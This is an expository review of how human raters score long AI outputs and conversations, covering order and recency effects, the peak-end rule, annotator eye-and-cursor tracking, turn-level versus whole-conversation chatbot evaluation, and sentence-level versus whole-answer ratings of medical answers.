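When items are complex, people give more weight to the later ones even if they answer only once, at the end, because they resort to processing the items one at a time. In a long series, people respond less and less to new items, so the early ones keep their influence.

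Scoring the quality of an unfinished answer is closer to estimating a level than to testing a claim. For such tasks, Hogarth and Einhorn set R equal to the previous score, so each new item pulls the score towards its own value. If three paragraphs deserve 2, 5 and 8 out of 10, and the rater always moves halfway towards the newest one, the running judgments are 2, 3.5 and 5.75. In the opposite order, they are 8, 6.5 and 4.25. To reach the mean of 5 in both orders, the rater would have to move halfway for the second paragraph, a third of the way for the third, and a quarter for a fourth. A rater who doesn't reduce the adjustments in this way will give the ending extra weight.

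### Tests of the model

Accounting researchers have often tested the model because auditors and tax advisers receive evidence piece by piece. *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005), a literature review, describes the model as integral to the field's research on belief revision. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) reported that auditors gave more weight to later evidence, as the model predicts.

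The most direct support comes from *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993), which made comparisons both between people and within the same person. When the evidence was mixed, later items had more influence on judgments (recency), and this effect was larger when the items were further apart in value, as the formula implies. Recency persisted after people had training meant to help them understand the task, so confusion about the instructions is an unlikely explanation.

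Results also depend on who is judging. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts found that the order of information affected experienced tax professionals but the client's preferred outcome did not. Inexperienced professionals were affected by the client's preference but not by the order. Experts can therefore be subject to order effects, and results from novice annotators may not apply to them.

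The model also assumes that the previous answer sums up everything the person has learned so far. Sarnoff, in a working paper on inference from gradually arriving information, finds that people process signals in aggregate. If raters do this, they may draw on the earlier paragraphs again for each running judgment instead of only adjusting their last score. They can easily do so when the earlier text is on screen.

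The recency results support the model's prediction for repeated answers but don't test its prediction of primacy in a single final answer. They also come from evidence presented in an arbitrary order. It shouldn't matter which of two citations a rater checks first, so any effect of order there is a mistake. In the tenant's answer, the order carries information because a correction has to follow the error it corrects, so giving the later paragraph extra weight may be right.

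### Whether rating along the way changes the final rating

Fredrickson and Kahneman compared final verdicts with and without continuous rating, but only across their two film studies. Students who used a knob to rate the clips continuously gave final ratings of their own pleasure or discomfort, while students without the knob ranked the clips by how they would affect most people. When students knew about the ranking in advance, their average rankings correlated with the knob group's average final ratings at 0.81 for pleasant clips and 0.86 for aversive ones. When students ranked from memory without warning, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.86.

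This comparison is weak evidence for collecting ratings moment by moment, although Schäfer, Zimmermann and Sedlmeier (2014), in *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences*, treat it as an important justification. The researchers did not randomly assign people to rate or not to rate, and the two groups answered different questions. A correlation between clip averages can also stay high when continuous rating pulls every score towards the middle, because the order of the clips hardly changes. The clips were also chosen for their steadiness, so continuous rating had little opportunity to change how people weighed a beginning against an end.

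A stronger test used stimuli that clearly got better or worse. Ariely (1998), in *Combining Experiences Over Time*, placed one finger of each of 40 volunteers in a vise and adjusted the pressure to that person's pain threshold. The pressure then followed one of seven patterns for 10, 20 or 40 seconds. Everyone went through all 21 combinations twice, once in each of two blocks. In one block, they continuously moved a cursor to show their current pain and rated the overall pain after each trial. In the other, they gave only the overall rating. Half the volunteers began with each block. The scores below are rescaled so that each person's ratings average 50 with a standard deviation of 10.

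| Pressure pattern | Overall rating only | Continuous rating, then overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | 58.9 | 55.2 |
| Falling | 48.3 | 51.4 |
| Falling, then rising | 56.3 | 54.6 |
| Rising, then falling | 51.7 | 52.0 |
| Steady, low | 35.0 | 36.0 |
| Steady, medium | 40.7 | 43.9 |
| Steady, high | 57.0 | 59.0 |

The rising and falling patterns are mirror images with the same total pressure. People rated the rising one 10.6 points higher when they gave only an overall rating, but only 3.8 points higher when they had also rated continuously. Continuous rating had no significant effect on the average across all patterns, so comparing only the averages would have missed this. Ariely suggests that people drew on their earlier ratings when they gave the overall one, which pulled it towards the mean of those ratings. That explains the rising and falling patterns well, but it is less obvious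 why steady medium and steady high pressure also got higher ratings.

*On the Making of an Experience* (Ariely and Zauberman, 2000) repeated the comparison with separate groups. In the study, 54 students heard annoying sounds that rose or fell in volume, and some were randomly assigned to rate their annoyance throughout. All the students rated each whole sequence from 0 to 100. Among students who gave only this final rating, sequences that grew louder at the end averaged 79.6 and those that grew quieter averaged 52.0. Among students who also rated continuously, the averages were 76.2 and 57.7, so the gap was about a third smaller. The p-values reported for the two shifts, 0.046 and 0.024, appear to be one-tailed; two-tailed values would be about 0.09 and 0.05. The overall test provides much stronger evidence that continuous rating changed the effect of the pattern (p < 0.002).

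The same students heard every pattern both as an unbroken sound and with five-second silences that split it into parts. Splitting the sound reduced the gap from about 30 points to about 15. In a second experiment, 120 students watched simulated share portfolios rise and fall and rated their satisfaction as investors. Continuous rating and division into steps each reduced the effect of the trend again. *Differential partitioning of extended experiences* (Ariely and Zauberman, 2003) added four experiments in which more division led people to weight the parts more equally.

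Ariely and Zauberman argue that rating an experience as it happens has the same effect as dividing it into parts, because people who stop to report a level break the experience into stretches at that level. They suppose that once a stretch is over, people remember an overall verdict on it and forget its shape. In their numerical example, a viewer's enjoyment of a play runs 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, and the viewer scores the play by averaging the mean with the final value. Judged as a whole, the play scores 7.75, and a play with the same values in reverse order scores 5.25. If the viewer scores each of three two-part acts this way and then averages the results, the plays score 6.75 and 6.25. If every moment is a separate act, both score 6.5.

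Ariely worked on all of these experiments, so independent replication would be valuable. In 2021 *PNAS* retracted a 2012 paper on honesty that he wrote with four colleagues, because one of its studies used fabricated data. He has denied fabricating the data. The retraction does not concern the experiments on pain, sound and share portfolios.

In Hogarth and Einhorn's model, answering repeatedly makes the ending count for more, while in Ariely's experiments it made the ending count for less. This is probably because the repeated answers covered different things. In the model, each answer covers everything so far, and the last one is also the final verdict. Ariely's volunteers rated only the pain of the moment, then gave a separate verdict on the whole, for which they could average their earlier ratings. If this is right, asking "How good is the answer so far?" after every paragraph should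 increase the influence of the ending, and asking "How good is this paragraph?" should reduce it. None of these experiments asked people both kinds of question about the same material.

The effect also complicates the evidence on averages and the peak-end rule. To compute the average of someone's momentary ratings, researchers have to collect those ratings. In a study by Schäfer and colleagues, 54 students rated the intensity of their emotions throughout 11 unfamiliar songs, and their average rating was the main influence on their overall rating. Every student rated continuously, and doing so may have increased the average's influence.

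### How annotators read before they choose

People who compare two chatbot answers usually give only one judgment, after both answers have been on the screen, and they may not have read everything by then. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded what 300 annotators looked at while choosing the more helpful of two responses. The text was blurred except around the cursor, so the cursor's path showed which words each person had uncovered and for how long. Three annotators judged each of the 1,000 pairs, and the responses averaged about 140 words.

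Annotators skipped few words at the start of a response and more towards the end. They also skipped more words in the response they rejected (21.7 on average) than in the one they chose (15.6). de Langis and colleagues infer that people often decide partway through. Some preferences that developers record as whole-output judgments may therefore be closer to running judgments that stopped early. An annotator who gave up on the tenant's answer after its second paragraph would miss the correction in the third. Skipping could also be harmless, since chatbot answers often end with predictable offers of further help. Annotators who agreed with each other had uncovered almost the same share of the words as those who disagreed (58% against 57%).

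In 54% of trials, annotators went back to the prompt or a response after looking elsewhere on the screen. They returned to the response they eventually chose in 38% of cases and to the one they rejected in 25%. Of those who reread anything, 74% ended on their chosen response, perhaps to confirm a decision they had already made. Because annotators returned to the rejected response less often, rereading is a poor safeguard against having misjudged it.

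Annotators who agreed with each other reread more, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315. These are correlations, and difficult pairs could cause both slow reading and disagreement, so making annotators reread might not make them agree more.

An annotator can linger on an odd phrase without disapproving of the response. In one example, a user asks for flavourings for beef patties, and a response says that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon. The annotator lingered on that phrase and still chose the response. This is one person's record, so it does not establish a general pattern. The method may also affect what it measures, because uncovering text with a cursor is slower than ordinary reading. In a pilot survey of 68 people, 20 mentioned the cursor tracking,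 and seven of those complained, mostly that it slowed them down.

### Asking only where the rating is likely to change

If frequent questions disturb the final judgment, one remedy is to ask fewer of them. *PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this when people label their own feelings while watching a recording of something they have just done, such as playing a video game. Labelling a whole recording roughly doubles the length of a session, and people become less reliable as they tire.

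PREFAB first predicts how a player's feelings changed over the session. Its model is trained on comparisons between pairs of moments, using a formula like Bradley-Terry with an added option for "equal". The training data came from more than 120 people who played nine games and recorded changes in how aroused they felt. The player then labels only the stretches around points where the predicted curve changes abruptly, and the system fills in the rest by interpolation. In a study by Moon and colleagues with 25 participants, PREFAB reduced mental and physical workload compared with full labelling and raised people's confidence in their labels, without lowering label quality. It saved time only under some conditions.

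Moon and colleagues base the method partly on the peak-end rule, but the rule gives it limited support. The rule concerns which moments predict an overall rating, while interpolation assumes that nothing important happens between the labelled moments. PREFAB also treats each abrupt change as a peak, although a long stretch of intense feeling may contain no abrupt change.

The equivalent for a written answer would be to ask for a score only at paragraphs where a model predicts that the rating will change. This could work for obvious turning points, such as an apology followed by a correction. It would be riskier for a false claim in the middle of fluent text, because the model might predict no change and the rater would never be asked. Asking only at certain points also hints to the rater that something has happened there. Fewer interruptions should affect the final rating less, but the user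 study examined workload, confidence and label quality, and did not test whether selective labelling changes a later judgment of the whole session.

### A group that rates only at the end

A test with AI outputs would randomly assign readers to four groups. One would give only a final rating, a second would score the output so far after each paragraph, and a third would score each paragraph separately. Because silences alone changed the ratings of sounds, a fourth group should see the text in the same parts without rating any of them. Otherwise, an effect of breaking up the text could be mistaken for an effect of rating it along the way.

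The study should include outputs that improve and outputs that get worse, and compare the gap between their ratings across groups, because Ariely's overall averages barely moved while the gap between rising and falling pain shrank by nearly two-thirds. The final-only group should be free to reread or skip, as annotators normally are.

Measuring agreement also requires the final-only group. Ariely used the time people spent at each level of momentary pain to predict their overall ratings. The momentary ratings explained 46% of the variance in overall ratings from the same trials, but only 16% when the overall ratings of the same stimuli came from a block without continuous rating. Some of the drop is noise, since the same pressure can feel different on another occasion. But a study that takes both kinds of judgment from the same people in one sitting would produce only the higher figure. A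 fairer estimate would correlate one group's running judgments with the ratings of another group that gave only final ratings, averaging over enough raters in each group to reduce noise.

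## Turns and whole conversations

A conversation with a chatbot divides into turns, each made up of a message and its reply. Researchers can ask for a rating after every reply and another at the end, often from the person who was talking to the chatbot. Each rating of a reply covers only that reply instead of everything so far, so, like the knob ratings in the film study, it is not quite a running judgment.

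### Five methods compared

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared five ways of judging which of two chatbots is better. Their work predates ChatGPT, and their four chatbots are tiny by current standards. The main one, BlenderBot3B, had 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns). Its developers trained it on Reddit posts and then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on dialogues. Each of the other three differed from it in one respect: one had only 90 million parameters, one had no minimum reply length, and one, Reddit3B, was not fine-tuned.

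Paid workers chatted with these systems while playing an invented character. Every conversation opened with "Hi!" and ended once each side had spoken six times. Raters chose which chatbot they would prefer for a long conversation, which seemed more human and which was more interesting.

| Method | What the rater did |
|---|---|
| Single chatbot, per turn | Marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting |
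| Single chatbot, whole conversation | Scored the chatbot from 1 to 5 on the same qualities at the end |
| Pairwise, per turn | Chose between two chatbots' replies after every message |
| Pairwise, whole conversation | Read two finished conversations and chose the better chatbot |
| Pairwise, self-chat | Did the same with conversations each chatbot had held with itself |

The same workers gave both kinds of single-chatbot rating. Smith and colleagues converted these into win rates by repeatedly drawing one rating at random for each of two chatbots and counting how often BlenderBot3B's was higher. The table below gives BlenderBot3B's win rates for preference and humanness.

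| BlenderBot3B against | Question | Pairwise, per turn | Pairwise, whole | Pairwise, self-chat | Single, per turn | Single, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit3B (no fine-tuning) | Preference | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |
| | Humanness | 93% | 54% | 61% | 62% | 73% |
| No minimum reply length | Preference | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| | Humanness | 79% | 77% | 83% | 52% | 59% |
| 90 million parameters | Preference | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
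| | Humanness | 54% | 61% | 55% | 52% | 66% |

Judged by per-turn choices alone, BlenderBot3B seemed far more human-like after fine-tuning, but readers who compared whole conversations found almost no difference. Neither method is better in general, because whole-conversation scores separated the large chatbot from the small one more clearly.

Smith and colleagues expected BlenderBot3B to be the best of the four chatbots, so they treat a higher win rate for it as a sign of a more sensitive method. Because they had no independent measure of quality, the table shows how strongly each method separates the chatbots, not how often it picks the right one.

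### Why the methods differ in sensitivity

Part of the gap comes from how Smith and colleagues combined the workers' choices. The 93% is a share of conversations rather than replies. They dropped the first turn and awarded each conversation to the chatbot that won most of the other five, because these settings separated the chatbots most clearly. Counting every choice equally over all six turns gives 80% for preference and 81% for humanness.

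A majority vote magnifies a steady advantage. BlenderBot3B won 82% of the preference choices in turns two to six. If each choice were independent, a chatbot with that success rate would win at least three of the five turns in 96% of conversations. A reader who compares two finished conversations gives only one verdict, so errors can't cancel out. But the voting rule does not fully explain the gap, because the plain averages of 80% and 81% are also well above the readers' 70% and 54%.

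The raters also had different roles. Reddit3B often wrote replies that made little sense in context. Smith and colleagues suggest that this is obvious to someone who has just typed a message and is waiting for an answer, but less so to someone reading a stranger's transcript. The reasons workers wrote for choosing BlenderBot3B over Reddit3B fit this suggestion, since they often included words such as "follows", "responds" and "acknowledges". Differences in length are easiest to see when two conversations are side by side, which may be why both pairwise methods detected them and the single-chatbot ratings barely did.

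Per-turn choices can also depend on details that hardly matter to the conversation as a whole. Raters preferred BlenderBot3B to its smaller version in only 26% of first-turn choices, apparently because the smaller one was more likely to start with a greeting.

### How choosing a reply changes the conversation

In the pairwise per-turn method, the conversation continued from whichever reply the worker chose. By the sixth turn of a preference test between BlenderBot3B and Reddit3B, BlenderBot3B had written about four of the five earlier replies, so Reddit3B was mostly building on a better chatbot's replies.

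This could help the weaker system, because its rejected replies disappear. It never has to recover from them, and the worker has less chance to notice that it repeats or contradicts itself. It could also hurt the weaker system, which has to continue in a style that is not its own. In a whole-conversation comparison, every mistake stays in the transcript and affects what the person says next.

The two methods therefore measure different abilities, and more ratings would not remove this difference. A per-turn choice shows which chatbot writes the better next reply in a shared conversation, while a whole-conversation choice shows which one produces the better conversation on its own. A chatbot that ends every reply with a friendly question might win most per-turn choices and still be tiring to talk to.

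Smith and colleagues also tried mixing the methods, with one per-turn choice for every five whole-conversation choices from self-chats. In the preference test against Reddit3B, this gave a win rate of 69%, only slightly above the 66% from self-chats alone.

### Which turns count towards the final score

The single-chatbot ratings allow a more direct comparison of parts and wholes, because the same worker rated every reply and then the whole conversation. Smith and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted the final score from the six earlier ratings. They found generally larger coefficients for later turns, which they interpret as a possible recency effect.

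Better memory for recent replies is one explanation. Another is that the opening turns were mostly greetings and pleasantries, which reveal little about a chatbot, so even a rater with perfect memory would give them less weight. The workers had rated each reply separately before giving the final score. In Ariely's experiments, rating the parts reduced the influence of the ending, so the effect might be larger in people who rate only at the end, but this study had no such group.

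### Annotators and users disagree

Smith's single-chatbot workers judged conversations they had taken part in, but developers often use outside annotators instead. In *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*, Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021) found that participants' overall ratings relate differently to the quality of individual replies than annotators' do. Members of the public talked aloud to an Amazon chatbot and could rate the conversation afterwards. Annotators later marked each reply in 687 of these conversations as acceptable or not, and scored each conversation from 1 to 5. They could see the complete conversation, so their marks on the replies are part judgments.

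*What is wrong with you?* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2022), the fuller version of the study, gives the correlations. It also includes a measure of how positive or negative the users sounded, which a model estimated from their words and voices.

| Average over the conversation | Correlation with annotators' overall ratings | Correlation with users' overall ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' marks for replies | 0.50 | 0.16 |
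| Users' estimated sentiment | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The average of annotators' marks for individual replies predicts an annotator's overall verdict moderately well, but it predicts the user's only weakly, with a correlation of 0.16. Shared errors may raise the first correlation, because annotators supplied both the marks and the overall ratings, while the second compares judgments from different people.

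Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that users forgot the earlier turns. The conversation was spoken, so users could not look back at it, while annotators could reread the transcript. If this is right, users' ratings should depend mainly on the last few turns. The 2021 version reports that later turns have more effect on overall scores, but it does not separate users from annotators. Users' average sentiment, which gives early and late turns equal weight, correlated at 0.38 with their ratings. This suggests that the ratings reflected more than the ending, although the correlation could also arise if users who started in a good mood stayed in one.

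A rival explanation is that the two groups wanted different things. The annotators were checking whether each reply was appropriate. People who chat with a voice assistant in their own time may want amusement or company, and an appropriate reply can be dull. This would explain why the users' own reactions predicted their ratings better than the annotators' marks did. This explanation is hard to separate from a possibility Ghazarian and colleagues raise, that the annotators missed the tone of voice because they read only transcripts.

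They also mention that ratings on a five-point scale are noisy, but noise alone is unlikely to explain the drop from 0.50 to 0.16. If the true relationship were equally strong in both groups, users' ratings would have to be only about a tenth as reliable as annotators'. Ratings that noisy could not correlate above about 0.32 with anything unless the two shared errors, yet users' ratings correlated at 0.38 with sentiment. The margin is small, though, and a passing mood could have caused shared errors by affecting both a user's voice and their rating.

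The figures fit the explanation that users and annotators had different aims or information somewhat better than the explanation that users forgot the early turns. Researchers could test this directly by asking users to reread the transcript and rate the conversation again. The new ratings should move closer to the annotators' if users had forgotten the early turns, but change little if they had wanted something else from the conversation.

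The Alexa recordings are private, but the team released a written dataset, ConTurE, with 119 conversations and about 1,000 chatbot replies. Three crowd workers scored each reply as 0, 1 or 2. Their agreement was only fair, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that works for more than two raters) of 0.31. Crowd workers also gave the overall ratings, during an earlier research competition. ConTurE has no ratings from the people who held the conversations, so we can't use it to check whether users and annotators disagree in text as well.

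### A search for the peak-end rule

Conversation would be a good test of the peak-end rule because it is more varied than a film clip and the person rating it helps shape it. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Modelling retrospective evaluation of situational interdependence in conversations*, Uno (2024) looked for the rule in three-minute video calls between people choosing a partner for a later task. After each call, the participants rated five aspects of the situation, such as how far their interests conflicted and which of them had more power.

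Nobody rated these aspects during the calls, so Uno had a language model, Llama 2, fill in the same questionnaire for each thing a person said. Uno then used several formulas to predict the person's real rating from the model's estimates. The measure was R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

Every formula scored below zero on all five aspects. For mutual dependence (how much each person's actions affected the other), the peak-end average scored −0.50 and the plain average −0.24. The plain average also scored higher on the other four aspects, though for power the difference could be chance. Fitting separate weights for the peak and the end raised the mutual dependence score to −0.01, but always guessing the average rating did just as well.

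Uno concludes that the peak-end rule was absent, but the result is weak evidence about people because the model's estimates were poor. When Llama 2 estimated a speaker's final ratings from a whole transcript, it made larger errors than a constant guess on all five aspects. Its estimates for some questions hardly changed during a call, and many calls contained little besides introductions and small talk. The five aspects also differ greatly from the pain and pleasure in the original experiments, since the moment when someone seems to have the most power, for example, may not be intense or memorable.

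### Newer studies of language-model assistants

Research on current assistants often uses models to produce labels that people used to supply. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to estimate user satisfaction in conversations about programming. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tests assistants that use outside tools, with models playing the user and judging the result. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses labels from the original users.

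| Study | Source of turn labels | Source of whole-conversation labels | Extra weight for later turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | People, during the chat | People, at the end or from transcripts | Measured |
| Ghazarian and colleagues | Annotators; a model for sentiment | Users and annotators | Measured |
| Uno | A model | The people in the conversation | Tested with the model's labels |
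| Wang and colleagues | Users, after the conversation | Users, on specific qualities only | Not measured |
| Zhang and colleagues | A model, with human checks | Student annotators | Assumed |
| Gholami and colleagues | A model | A model | Not measured |

Wang and colleagues recruited 115 Chinese speakers to plan meals, gifts, trips and courses of study with an assistant. Participants rated 8,060 replies from 1 to 5 and gave 84% of them a 4 or 5. They did so in a questionnaire after each conversation, when they already knew how it had turned out, so these are judgments of parts of a finished conversation. The questionnaire also asked about qualities of the whole conversation, such as level of detail, but not about overall satisfaction, so these data don't test Wang and colleagues' suggestion that a few key turns may dominate the final experience.

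Their results do bear on the disagreement between annotators and users. When models judged replies without knowing anything about the user, their scores correlated with the user's own at only 0.13 to 0.21. A model given a summary of how the same user had rated replies in other kinds of task reached 0.36, but copying the user's score for a similar earlier reply reached 0.33. Much of the summary's benefit may therefore come from showing how generously the user scores, rather than what they want. Human annotators might do better than these models, but they too would usually lack this information.

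Wang and colleagues then used the 0.36 model as the judge in a benchmark called PersTurnBench, which compares newer assistants by having each one write a single reply at 300 fixed points in the old conversations. Raters' choices therefore can't change the later context, as they do in Smith's per-turn method. But the test ends after one reply, so an assistant's score doesn't drop if that reply would have caused trouble two turns later. The satisfaction scores are also predictions, since no user rated the new replies.

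Zhang and colleagues studied 378 programming conversations from large public collections. A DeepSeek model scored the user's satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5, and human reviewers agreed with it in over 87% of the cases they checked. Satisfaction was lower in longer conversations. Bug fixing made up 11.5% to 15.1% of the work in conversations of two to four turns, and about a quarter in those of five or six turns. Conversations that branched into several lines of enquiry averaged 5.7 turns and ended with a mean score of 2.80.

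These results do not show that length itself makes people dissatisfied. A user who gets working code in the second turn can leave, while one who gets broken code has to keep asking. Zhang and colleagues give much the same explanation. Under this explanation, duration neglect could still hold among conversations that go equally well.

The study had no overall ratings from users, so student annotators scored 112 whole conversations, deliberately giving later turns more weight to reflect the recency effect from psychology. Their scores therefore cannot be evidence that users give later turns more weight. This weighting may also partly explain the study's finding that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o overestimate satisfaction. If a conversation gets worse as it goes on, a score that favours the ending will be lower than one that treats all turns equally.

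### Good dialogue and completed tasks

Gholami and colleagues tested nine assistants on 2,620 problems, each with a vague opening request and two follow-ups. In one example, the simulated user asks when "a big game" is on, and the assistant has to find out that the user means a Lakers basketball game in October. One model judged whether the assistant had fully met each request. It also scored the whole dialogue on a fixed rubric of correctness (weighted 30%), consistency, relevance and efficiency (20% each), and adaptability (10%).

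| Assistant | Rubric score | Requests completed | All three completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.817 | 56.3% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.809 | 69.6% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.685 | 67.9% | 37.7% |

Of the nine assistants, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rubric score but the second-lowest completion rate. It made the fewest tool calls, which helped its efficiency score, and in one dialogue it scored 0.925 on the rubric despite failing all three requests. GLM-5.2 ranked second on completion and seventh on the rubric. Across all nine, the rank correlation between rubric scores and completion was 0.23, but with so few assistants the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8.

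How the three requests were combined mattered much less. Ranking the assistants by the share of requests completed gave almost the same order as ranking them by the share of dialogues with all three completed, with a correlation of 0.97. The first measure is a mean, and the second works like a minimum because one failed request fails the dialogue. Some of this agreement is automatic, since both measures use the same pass-or-fail labels. Even so, switching from dialogue quality to task completion would be more likely to change which of these assistants a developer chose than switching between the two aggregation rules.

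People checked a sample of the model's judgments. Kappa was 0.68 for task completion and 0.53 for the rubric, so the less reliable rubric scores may explain some of the disagreement between the two measures. Neither measure records what real users thought of the conversation or whether they later regretted relying on an answer.

All nine assistants completed a smaller share of follow-up requests than of opening ones. Completion rates fell by 2 to 16 percentage points between the first request and the third. However, the model judging each request received only the part of the dialogue that dealt with that request, so it could mark a correct answer as a failure if the answer relied on information the assistant had looked up for an earlier request. Gholami and colleagues have not measured how much of the drop this causes.

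## Sentences and clips against whole texts and videos

A conversation is already divided into turns, but someone has to decide where to cut an essay or a video. A bad cut can create apparent errors, as Sperber, Bojar and colleagues found in *Evaluating the IWSLT2023 Speech Translation Tasks* (2024). They wanted professional translators to score the same stretches of talks translated by different systems, so software cut every system's text at matching points. One German segment was separated from its main verb, which ended up in the previous segment. A translator who saw only that segment would have marked it down for an error that the translation did not contain. Sperber and colleagues therefore showed translators the neighbouring segments too.

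Even when people scoring individual sentences or clips can see the context, they can reach different judgments from people scoring the whole text or video. The size of the difference depends on which quality they are scoring.

### Medical answers rated both ways

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) found that raters agree more about whether a long summary is faithful to its source when they judge it in small units. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this also holds for other qualities, in a field where experts often disagree.

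The study used 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app. Each question had three answers, from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. Newer language models have since overtaken these two. Six physicians with 3 to 15 years of experience rated the 300 answers, with three physicians assigned to each. In one format, they rated the whole answer. In the other, they saw the whole answer with one sentence highlighted and rated that sentence in context, for up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer. Each physician used both formats in separate batches, and the format that came first varied by answer.

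The physicians rated whether an answer agreed with current medical knowledge (correctness), addressed the question asked (relevance), and mentioned dangers or reasons to avoid a treatment (risk communication). Bologna and colleagues compared these ratings sentence by sentence, and also combined each physician's ratings into a pass or fail for the whole answer. An answer failed on correctness if any sentence was incorrect, and passed on relevance or risk communication if at least one sentence was good on that quality.

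| Quality | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement by sentence (two analyses) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Physicians agreed more on correctness when they rated by sentence, but much less on relevance. For risks, the improvement depended on the analysis, so Bologna and colleagues draw no firm conclusion.

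Their explanation is that a sentence's correctness can be judged on its own, while its relevance depends on the sentences around it. A physician can check "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure" against medical knowledge without reading the rest of the answer. But a sentence about how the kidneys regulate blood pressure may look like a digression until the next sentence uses it to explain why the patient should avoid a drug. One physician might then call it relevant, while another might object that it doesn't answer the question. Someone rating the whole answer doesn't have to decide whether that one sentence is relevant.

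Omissions are even harder to rate sentence by sentence, because a missing warning isn't in any sentence. The rater has to imagine what a good answer would include and notice that it isn't there. Physicians agreed poorly about risks even when they rated whole answers, so showing them more text does not solve the problem. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying a checklist of risks.

Whether a sentence is correct can also depend on the rest of the answer. One sentence might suggest ibuprofen and a later one aspirin. Each could be reasonable advice alone, but taking both raises the risk of bleeding. A physician who sees the whole answer on screen could notice this, but the form has no obvious place to record it.

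### How much of the agreement is automatic

The agreement figures are values of Randolph's kappa. Unlike the kappa in the fetal heart example, it assumes that people who guess would choose every option equally often. With k options, it is

κ = (observed agreement − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

This version of kappa avoids misleadingly low values when experts nearly always give the same rating, but it can be high merely because almost everything gets a favourable rating. Averaged over the three sources, correctness scores were about 0.97 for sentences and 0.88 for whole answers. If two physicians ignored the text and ticked "correct" at random 97% of the time, dividing the rest equally between the other two options, their kappa would be 0.91. At 88%, it would be 0.67. The reported kappas were close to these values, at 0.90 for sentences and 0.74 for whole answers.

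For relevance, average scores were about 0.72 by sentence and 0.85 for whole answers. The same calculation gives 0.34 and 0.60, compared with reported agreement of 0.32 and 0.71. The calculation is approximate because it treats an average score as the share of favourable ratings, and it does not mean that the physicians were guessing. But much of the difference in agreement between the formats could come from how often physicians approved of what they read, rather than how consistently they told good from bad. The idea that correctness is local is still plausible, but the agreement figures support it less than they seem to.

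Six answers that each physician rated again at the end of the study were too few to show which format gives more repeatable ratings.

### True sentences in answers that score poorly

Physicians' own answers averaged 0.78 for correctness when other physicians rated whole answers and 0.99 when they rated individual sentences.

| Source of the answers | Average length in tokens | Correctness: whole / by sentence | Relevance: whole / by sentence | Risks: whole / by sentence |
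|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 106 | 0.78 / 0.99 | 0.70 / 0.64 | 0.03 / 0.29 |
| GPT-4 | 124 | 0.92 / 0.98 | 0.91 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 170 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.94 / 0.74 | 0.38 / 0.31 |

The physicians' answers were rated the least correct of the three when judged whole, but level with GPT-4's or slightly ahead when judged sentence by sentence.

Raters of whole answers must have taken marks off correctness for something other than false sentences. Otherwise, answers made of true sentences would have scored near 1 in both formats. Unrated false sentences could explain only a little of the gap between the formats, because three-quarters of the answers had fewer than eight sentences, so six ratings covered most of the text, and the physicians' answers were the shortest.

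Bologna and colleagues suspect that people mistake longer answers for more informative ones, and that rating one sentence at a time prevents this. The averages only partly support this explanation. GPT-4's answers were only 18 tokens longer than the physicians' but scored 0.14 higher when rated whole. Llama's answers were 46 tokens longer than GPT-4's but scored only 0.01 higher. Length alone does not explain this pattern well, although scores near the top of a scale have little room to rise.

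Omission is at least as plausible an explanation. Suppose a patient asks whether a painkiller is safe to take with another medicine, and a physician replies with two true sentences that leave out a dangerous interaction. A rater might reasonably say that the whole answer does not agree with current medical knowledge. The physicians' answers scored just 0.03 for communicating risks when rated whole, so they evidently left out warnings that raters wanted. If omission explains the difference, the 0.78 better reflects whether patients were told what they need to know, and the 0.99 is too high.

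A general impression of an answer could also have affected all its ratings. The physicians' answers scored lowest for relevance in both formats, and a rater who found an answer curt might have marked it down for correctness too. Three sets of averages cannot separate these explanations, but researchers could test them by adding true but useless sentences to some of the physicians' answers and the missing warnings to others, up to the same length. Both additions would raise the correctness score for the whole answer if length bias were responsible, but only the warnings would raise it if omission were.

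Bologna and colleagues recommend rating individual sentences for correctness, especially when comparing systems, and say that whole-answer ratings are adequate for relevance. This advice makes sense for a developer who wants to find false statements. But using only the sentence ratings as a reward would not train a model to include warnings, because every sentence in an answer can be correct even when the answer leaves out the most important fact.

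### Rating three sentences instead of six

Physicians spent an average of 239 seconds rating a whole answer and 460 seconds rating six of its sentences. They found the sentence format harder but were no less confident in their ratings. Bologna and colleagues therefore tested whether three sentences would be enough. Scores from three correlated above 0.8 with scores from all six, at about half the cost.

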